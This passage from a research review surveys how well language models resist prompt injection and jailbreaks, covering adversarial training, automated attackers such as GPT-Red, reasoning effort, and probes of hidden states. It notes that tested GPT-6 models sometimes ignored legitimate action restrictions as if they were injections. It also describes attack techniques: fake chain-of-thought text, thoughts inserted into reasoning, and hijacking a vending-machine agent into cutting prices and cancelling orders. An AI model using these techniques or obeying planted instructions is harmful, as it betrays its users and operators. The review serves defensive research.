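where c is a constant for that model. When the developer doubles the defence compute, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of 2^s. At a slope of 1, the attacker's cost would also double. At a slope of 0.5, it would rise only 1.4 times, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. The developer would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost, and 100 times as much to raise it tenfold.

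The measured slope was below 1 at every model size, so an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the developer did. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from those used in training.

Larger models helped the developer mainly by increasing the compute an attacker needed at every level of defence compute. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters.

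The slope compares growth rates, so it also leaves out how often each side has to spend compute. A developer trains the model once, while the attacker in this study has to spend compute again on every text, so an attack can still require a lot of compute even when the slope favours the attacker. Real attackers can sometimes avoid this repetition, because a single prompt may work on many tasks and models, as both Gray Swan competitions found.

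### Earlier evidence from Meta's models

For its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta trained chat models on different mixes of safety examples and ordinary helpful ones. The model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety examples than the one with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that looked suspicious. This fits the finding that larger classifiers need fewer examples, although Meta varied its general safety data, not only attacks made against the current model.

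Meta later trained its SecAlign models specifically against prompt injection. Each training example contains a user's task and a planted instruction, along with one answer that does the task and another that follows the planted instruction. Preference training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. On the INFUSE benchmark, this training helped the 70-billion-parameter model more than the 8-billion one, but attacks on the larger model still succeeded in 7.8% of runs. That leaves it fairly easy to break for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attack had a 7.8% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because successes cluster on the easier goals.

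### Training a model whom to obey

Instead of teaching a model to recognise particular attacks, a developer can train it to follow the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of whose instructions come first. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI define the correct behaviour with sets. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the highest authority. Then

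Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model should therefore obey a lower-ranking instruction whenever it can without breaking a higher-ranking one. For example, the system might ban the word "pixel" and a user might ask what the word means. The model can satisfy both by describing a tiny dot in a digital image without naming it, so it shouldn't refuse. If the user insists that the answer contain the word, no response can satisfy both, and the model should ignore that demand.

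Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks based on this rule. Each task's higher-ranking instruction, such as to include a certain word or never reveal a PIN, is easy to follow, and a short program can easily check whether the model followed it. They left out jailbreaks because judging those takes another language model, which the model in training could learn to fool.

Another model, without safety guardrails, writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass the check. The attacking model's parameters never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. This is the same min-max loop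 as before, except that a language model does the search.

The effects on GPT-5-Mini, where higher scores are better, were as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's fixed set of injections against agents | 0.44 | 1.00 |
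| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model became much better at resisting users' conflicting instructions, while its science score stayed the same. So it did not gain the kind of general ability that these benchmarks measure, but it could have gained a narrower one, such as noticing conflicts more reliably.

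The conversations in the first three rows came from people attacking earlier OpenAI models and differ from the training tasks, so the model had learned something fairly general. But its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions did not change, and its scores on the two injection tests improved by very different amounts. The perfect score on OpenAI's own injections is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because those attacks were fixed in advance.

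The training also carried over to harmful requests. When the system message gave the trained model a written safety policy on what to refuse, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7% without a loss of helpfulness. Guo and colleagues think this works because a user's harmful request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

A more persistent attacker still made progress. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5, with its guardrails removed, to attack the finished model. Its success rate started low and climbed steadily as it learned. Having a second copy of the defended model check each answer slowed the attacker considerably, but that protection comes from the system around the model.

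The drawbacks include the drop in the user preference score and the slightly worse chat responses mentioned earlier. They would have been worse without the tasks that punish needless refusals. Leaving those tasks out raised average resistance from 0.941 to 0.957, but it lowered the score on harmless requests that look forbidden from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

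Some common precautions were also no longer worthwhile after adversarial training. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant but slightly less capable. In the trained model, precautions of this kind reduced ability more and added little resistance, and some lowered resistance as well.

### GPT-Red, an attacker that learns too

The attacker in IH-Challenge could improve its messages, but it did not become more skilled at attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns at the same time as the models it attacks, a method known as self-play. Reinforcement learning rewards GPT-Red when it makes a defending model fail. It rewards the defenders when they resist and still finish their original task, so they can't earn their reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger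 and more varied attacks.

Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. OpenAI used about as much compute for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, and keeps the model for internal use.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, using scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts for either side, so some of the gap may reflect persistence more than skill. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents,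 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of attack, which uses a fake version of the model's chain of thought, worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and works on Sol less than 10% of the time. That rate could still be far above 0.05%, so some attacks may succeed much more often than the average.

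OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. OpenAI held the test scenarios out of training, but the attacker was the same, so the result may not carry over to people who attack in other ways.

OpenAI's results on known injections cover a longer period. In these tests, the attacker's instructions reach the model through search, other tools, or connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the following scores, where 1 is perfect.

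| Model | Injections through connectors | Stronger injections through search and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-Red's forerunners can't explain all of this, because OpenAI first used them in training with GPT-5.3, after the biggest jump on the connector test. Most of the improvement on the harder test came after OpenAI began using them.

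The new training, which was aimed at injections, seems to explain the models' greater resistance to them better than the rise in general capability over the same period. If greater capability made the models resistant to manipulation in general, their resistance to jailbreaks should have risen too. But in OpenAI's jailbreak test, which uses long conversations with an attacker who adapts, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that these results are only directional.

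### Two tests of GPT-5.6 that disagree

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, so we can compare how well this training works at different sizes. OpenAI publishes no parameter counts, but it refers to Terra and Luna as smaller than Sol, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for indirect injections to its system card in August. Anthropic had tested the same three models on Gray Swan's benchmark for its July card on Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each test and the failures on OpenAI's earlier test of known injections.

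| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known injections through search and tools | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

In OpenAI's indirect tests, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against the smallest model more than twice as often as against the largest.

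Both tests most likely used the July versions of the models, so a difference in versions is probably not the reason. Anthropic published its results in July, and OpenAI published the indirect ones on 3 August. New versions of Sol and Luna reached ChatGPT on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates.

The number of attempts doesn't explain the reversal either. If each scenario has its own chance of success and attempts within it are independent, differences between scenarios can only pull the 15-attempt rate below what the simple formula gives. Luna's rate for a single attempt must therefore be at least

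1 − (1 − 0.439)^(1/15) ≈ 3.8%

Sol's measured failure rate on single attempts was 3.1%, so Sol would still have done better than Luna. The same calculation gives a minimum of 2.4% for Terra, so Terra could have done better than Sol. The calculation also shows that the two tests may disagree less than the table suggests. If Luna is near its minimum, it fails only about 1.2 times as often as Sol. If Luna's failures cluster in a few scenarios as much as Sol's do, its rate would be nearer 8%, or about 2.5 times Sol's.

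Safeguards could account for some of Sol's lead. Anthropic accessed its rivals' models through their public services. OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with extra classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer, but it does not list Luna as having them. But these classifiers focus on sensitive domains, so they would probably block only some of the injections. The two tests may also have allowed different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August versions at the lowest reasoning setting.

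The attacks also came from different sources. Gray Swan's were general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's indirect attacks probably came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI used for the corresponding tests of GPT-6. If GPT-Red had refined its attacks mainly against Sol, they would work best on Sol, and Terra and Luna would seem more resistant than they are.

Adversarial training may bring models of all sizes to about the same level on familiar attacks, while size still helps against held-out ones. This would fit the results from Howe and colleagues' classifiers, where larger models did better when the attack changed. It would also explain why OpenAI's rates differ by less than one percentage point while Gray Swan's differ widely.

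Several simpler explanations also fit. OpenAI may have given its flagship more safety training, as companies often do. Luna may sometimes have been unable to complete the attacker's steps in OpenAI's scenarios, which would lower the attack success rate there. But that inability can't explain Luna's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it most often. Gray Swan's material also wasn't entirely new to OpenAI, which had its own copy of the earlier Arena, even if it kept those scenarios out of GPT-Red's training.

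The gap between Sol and Luna on Gray Swan's benchmark is probably real. The 24-point difference is about twice its standard error, even on the pessimistic assumption that each of the 28 scenarios counts as a single yes-or-no result. OpenAI's ordering deserves much less weight, because the differences between the models are small and an earlier OpenAI test ranked them differently, with Terra first and Luna last. The evidence that larger models better resist unfamiliar attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that training equalises the models on familiar ones.

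### What the GPT-6 results change

The ordering of OpenAI's models reversed in the next generation. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on the October 2026 release, gives OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the lower-tier model that serves free users. The table converts these scores to failure rates.

| OpenAI's tests | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in the instruction hierarchy | 0.01% | 0.21% |
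| Indirect injections | 2.87% | 4.20% |

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the models and to run these tests, so the attacks should count as familiar. Yet Luna failed about 20 times as often as Sol on the first test and about one and a half times as often on the second. If training made models of different sizes equally resistant to familiar attacks, the gaps should have been smaller. Both models fail so rarely on the first test that the difference hardly matters in practice, except against an attacker who could try thousands of times.

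Unequal training is a less likely explanation in this family than in most, though still possible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* describes training both models with methods similar to those used for the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Comparing generations is harder. Luna's indirect failure rate appears to have risen from 2.94% to 4.20% between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but a stronger attacker or a harder set of scenarios could also explain the increase.

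On jailbreaks, the difference between generations was larger than any visible effect of size. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted attacks over long conversations better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at every level of attacker effort. Luna is the economy model of its generation and is probably smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, the older flagship. OpenAI had updated its safety training with lessons from real use and had trained the new models to spot risks that become visible only across several messages. The GPT-6 models are also more capable, so training may not explain all of the improvement, but based on parameter count alone, we would have expected Luna to do worse.

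GPT-6 Astra improved in a similar way. OpenAI reports that it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including those from human attackers, and refuses fewer harmless ones. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of both kinds of request.

鲍 reports that, in tests of whether the GPT-6 models respect restrictions on their actions, the models still sometimes mistook an obstacle built into the test for a prompt injection. A model that makes this mistake may ignore a legitimate restriction as if an attacker had put it there.

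## Does reasoning before answering help?

Developers can also try to make a model more resistant by having it reason more before it answers. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers train models to do this mainly to solve harder problems. Many models have a setting for how much they reason, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model's size or parameters.

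### Why it could help or hurt

A model that reasons before answering can recall the rule that applies and check where an instruction came from. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o1 series. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, which contained 22 multiplication examples that all gave 42 as the answer. In its chain of thought, the model considered following the pattern, identified that the examples were all inside the block, and calculated that 66 × 53 is 3,498.

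Reasoning also gives attackers more ways to mislead a model. The model bases each step on the text so far, so one planted sentence or early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Attackers can also write fake reasoning, which Dziemian and colleagues found was the most successful of 27 kinds of attack in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% for all attacks, although most of the models there had reasoning turned off. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to justify a wrong answer. Even when its reasoning is correct, a model may not act on it. GPT-5.1, for example, worked out that the answer was 15 and then gave the user's answer of 7.

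### More reasoning in o1

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker made. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

The simplest tests used arithmetic and other mathematics problems. The attacker could write anything inside a block that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, however many examples the attacker used. In another test, the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained planted instructions, and more reasoning cut the ASR to zero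 in most settings.

The attack success rate did not always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted o1-mini to give seven times the correct answer, the rate was low with very little reasoning, rose with more, and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that with so little reasoning, o1-mini could not follow the attacker's pattern. Very weak agents can seem secure for the same reason.

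The researchers also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests and scored each model on its worst 10% of responses. Here too, resistance rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

However, more reasoning did little against another language model that could freely rewrite harmful requests, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Reasoning also did not clearly help against requests rephrased in the past tense. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker can remove the harmful purpose from a request, leaving a question that OpenAI's policy may allow the model to answer. The automatic grader still compares the answer with the original request and may count it as a successful attack. If so, some of the recorded failures were acceptable answers that more reasoning would not have changed.

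This explanation is plausible, but for the past-tense requests, the researchers reached it by reading responses after they saw that reasoning had not helped. To test it properly, they would have needed to classify the requests as clear or ambiguous beforehand.

### Forty attackers in a blind test

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The levels came in random order, and the attackers did not know which one they faced. They tried to get the model to produce content that broke OpenAI's policies on erotic material, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. After the attackers had found 20 successful prompts at each level, the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

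| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An average of 11.0 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 9% per attempt, and 22.6 to about 4%. The highest level of reasoning roughly halved the success rate but did not bring it near zero. With 20 successes per level, the difference between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error, and levels 2 to 4 are too close to rank.

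The bottom row probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. The lowest reasoning level was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against higher levels, while the highest was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against lower ones. If it takes a stronger prompt to succeed against more reasoning, the lowest level was tested on stronger prompts.

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. A developer could at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

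At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on those with a typical amount. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to provoke. But a strong attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm.

### Smaller open models and visible reasoning

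Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They allowed each model between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" so it would continue.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It also resisted more attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, rising from around 60% to 80%. Resistance to plainly harmful requests hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit.

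Wu and colleagues say the gain against injections came mainly from their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the models a better chance to notice and apply this rule. Part of the gain may also come from the test method, since a model that normally reasons at length may do badly when its reasoning is cut off after 100 tokens.

These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought, more reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept injected content out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. The researchers explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks, since each extra token is another chance to reveal something that should stay hidden.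 If the risk is 0.01% per token, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This assumes that the risk per token never falls below a fixed level, which may not hold once the reasoning includes a decision to keep something secret.

The harm from what a model writes in its reasoning depends on the attack. A model may mention an injected instruction only to reject it, which does no harm if the final answer is right. But if the attacker can read the reasoning, a password in it is a leak, and so are dangerous instructions, even if the final answer leaves them out.

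Hiding the reasoning from users solves only part of the problem, because some models can use tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call other software during their chain of thought. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted every injection with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. Attackers can also extract the reasoning. In a competition run by Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

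### When someone inserts a thought

A harder test is to insert text directly into the model's reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They began the model's chain of thought about one question with reasoning about another, then let the model continue.

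When asked directly, most of the models could tell that the inserted reasoning was about a different question, and larger models were better at this. Yet all the models struggled to recover when that reasoning appeared in their own chain of thought. In the worst case, inserted reasoning cut accuracy by 92%.

The larger models recovered less well from short insertions. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They found similar trends in two other model families. The small models went on to solve the original problem more often, so they were not just too weak to follow the distraction.

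The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, the model continued in the style of the inserted thought. It checked its work in 29 of the 30 but never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. An explicit instruction to look for and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

The same weakness allowed jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues asked the models harmless questions, then inserted a harmful request and a short jailbreak into the models' reasoning. The smallest model in each family resisted best. But when nearly the same text appeared in the user's message, the larger R1 models resisted better than the smaller ones. Whether size helped or hurt the R1 models therefore depended on where the attack appeared, which is hard to explain if resistance is a single capability that improves with size.

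Few attackers can write directly into a model's reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can, but most companies that sell access to closed models don't allow it. Text from a web search or another tool could reach a model partway through its reasoning, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether such text has the same effect.

### Thinking on and off

Companies often call this kind of reasoning "thinking" and let users turn it on or off. The two Gray Swan competitions included a few comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, thinking made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, while longer reasoning made a negligible difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

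In the later Arena, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,449 successful attacks against two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version that thinks before answering and 35% of the time against the version that doesn't. Participants had developed some of the attacks against the thinking version and none against the other, so the true benefit of thinking may be larger. But Moonshot released the two versions as separate models, so differences in their training could also explain the gap.

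Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more comparisons, all with attackers who adapted to the models' responses. The table shows the ASR per attempt without added safeguards. The figure with thinking comes first in each comparison.

| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser use, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
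| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.40% / 5.06% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.45% / 16.23% |

Thinking helped in five of these comparisons, hurt in three and made no difference in one. For Sonnet 4.5, it cut the ASR by about two-fifths in coding but more than doubled it in computer use. Such different effects on the same model suggest that thinking is not a general defence.

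Thinking also made much less difference against a persistent attacker. In computer-use tests, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded within 200 attempts for 92.9% of goals, with or without thinking. Attacks on each Opus model succeeded for 78.6% of goals with thinking and 85.7% without. These percentages are consistent with a test of 14 goals, in which case thinking protected each Opus model on one more goal.

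On Gray Swan's older benchmark, Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking. The attack success rate within 100 attempts was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without. Thinking had helped earlier Claude models on this benchmark, and Anthropic could not explain the change because it had no access to the scenarios. The benchmark had only 19 scenarios, so the gap amounts to little more than one scenario.

### Tests of reasoning effort in 2026

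Some newer models offer several levels of reasoning effort. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same automated attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at three levels. The attacks were prompt injections against agents that shopped, worked with code or handled everyday tasks.

| Reasoning effort | ASR per attempt | ASR within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
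| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort helped slightly at each step, but switching models made about ten times as much difference. At medium effort, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts 93.8% of the time against Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model. The attacker had trained against both of the models compared, so the gap between them is not simply a result of practice on one.

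*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that reasoning effort made a much larger difference. It spread the parts of a harmful request across a text, so a model had to piece them together to see what the user wanted. Without extra text around the parts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Across texts of different lengths, the rates were 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4%. At low effort, the model did worst on requests that took the most steps to piece together, and it improved most on those with more reasoning.

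Reasoning may help mainly when the model would otherwise miss the problem, which would explain the difference between the two studies. When a request is scattered, the model has to piece it together before it can recognise something to refuse. At low effort, Terra may already recognise most of the injections it is capable of recognising, so extra reasoning adds little. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and kinds of attack.

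Using more computation in some other way doesn't necessarily help. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models that can answer from an early layer instead of running all their layers. Answering early takes less computation, yet it consistently made the models harder to jailbreak with an optimised suffix, though the size of the effect varied widely between models.

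### Training a model to reason over a policy

The o1 models had already had safety training designed for reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduces a method by Guan and colleagues that teaches a model the text of written safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. It works in three steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the policy. Another model, acting as a judge, selects the good examples.
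2. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
3. Have the model answer more requests, and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that the judge finds consistent with the policy.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares the third step to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an AI judge instead of human raters. Ordinary refusal training mostly gives a model examples of requests to refuse, while deliberative alignment also teaches it the reasons for refusing, which it can apply to requests unlike those in its training.

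OpenAI did not release its policies or training data, so other researchers have built their own versions. *STAR-1* (2025) sorts harmful requests into eight categories, each with a policy stating its aim and the rules for responding. It uses only about 1,000 training examples. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, training models to reason from written guidelines made them considerably better at resisting attacks not included in their training. The researchers believe the models already had relevant safety knowledge and the training taught them to use it.

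Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for their tests, but the models they tested had already been trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policies through deliberative alignment, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). The tests with harmful requests relied on the policies the models had learned in training, while in the arithmetic tests the rule was in the prompt. The experiments therefore show what more reasoning adds when a model already has a rule to apply, but not what it would add without one.

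They argue that a model can respond safely under attack only if it can tell the parts of its input apart, clear rules exist, and it knows those rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They similarly claim that more reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

Reasoning therefore looks more like a way of applying a policy than an independent source of resistance. It helped most when the policy was clear, and little when it was ambiguous. The policy can come from the prompt instead of safety training. The open models that Wu and colleagues tested became better at ignoring injections when the prompt told them to, although most had no special training for this.

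A direct test would compare models with and without policy training, each at several levels of reasoning. The closest evidence comes from *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs to jailbreak the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. The model was most resistant after learning from example answers. It became less resistant after preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, did not restore the lost resistance. However, Tülu 3 does not reason at length before it answers, so a model that does might show a different pattern.

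Larger models may also be better at reasoning from a policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared reasoning models of several sizes as possible teachers for this kind of training, and the larger ones gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests. This fits the interaction hypothesis, in which training teaches the rule and a more capable model applies it to more cases.

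## Does the model fail to notice, or notice and comply?

A model can apply a policy only to something it has recognised. A model that obeys a planted instruction may be unable to notice that it was planted, or it may notice and be disposed to obey anyway. The final answer looks the same either way, so researchers have started looking for the difference inside the model.

### How researchers read and change internal activity

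A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer updates. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. A linear probe computes

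z = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that z is high when some property is present, such as an injected instruction, and low when it is absent. The model itself does not change. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher z than a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

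A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, one that tracks whether the text contains an injection and one that determines which tool the model calls. A probe could read the first number perfectly even if no later layer used it. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state partway through a run and checking whether the output changes. One such causal intervention, activation patching, copies all or part of a hidden state from one run into another.

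Probes can also learn to detect wording instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to recognise harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same datasets, but below 44% on harmful requests from other datasets, and zero in one case. The probes had mostly learned typical phrasing and trigger words. They still flagged most requests after the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent, such as making bread. A probe result is therefore weak evidence unless the probe has also been tested on unfamiliar datasets.

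### Agents that register an injection and obey it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran such a test on eight open models in AgentDojo, the simulation of office work that Zhu and Yang also used. Their probes used the hidden state just before the model began its reply to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The hardest test used attacks, work settings and system prompts that were all missing from the probes' training data.

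Probe AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 and showed no sign of rising with model size. Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.979, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 0.977. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test. But a probe for Qwen3-8B trained only in English also worked in Chinese (0.940), which simple word matching would not explain. Two models that had only been pretrained scored 0.964 and 0.945, so this information does not come from post-training.

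The models often obeyed the injections anyway. When an automated attacker revised its injections until they succeeded, the probes still detected them almost perfectly in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In some runs the model's chain of thought never mentioned the risk, and in others the model mentioned it but went ahead.

Dong and colleagues then added a short warning about injections to the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. The table shows ASR per attempt on their hardest attacks and the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

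| Model | ASR, before / after | Ordinary tasks, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 3.2% | 50.7% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 0.0% | 92.4% / 89.7% |

The low attack success rate against the smallest model probably reflects the model's limited ability, since it failed half of its ordinary tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model was the easiest to hijack, yet it resisted nearly all of these attacks once a warning prompted it to think about them. But the warning worked about as well when the researchers gave it at every step, so it may have helped the model recognise the attacks rather than act on a signal it already had. Even with the warning, the model still had to work out which text was planted.

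Small models may also have less access to what they encode. The researchers began each model's reasoning with two-option questions about what it had just read, and recorded which option it favoured. In seven models, the most informative question predicted injections with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.947. In Qwen3.5-2B, the best question reached only 0.753, far below its probe's score, but the question format may not suit a model that small.

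### When injected text passes for the user's

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models fail to notice who is speaking. Developers put tags around each piece of text to mark its source as the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers put the same web text inside each kind of tag and trained probes to identify the tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

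They then tested four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, on text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. The probes gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. The models apparently represented the text based on how it was written rather than how it was tagged.

This confusion predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% when the model's representation of the command least resembled that of user text to 70% when it most resembled it. Attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning worked 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model had rewritten the same argument in a different style.

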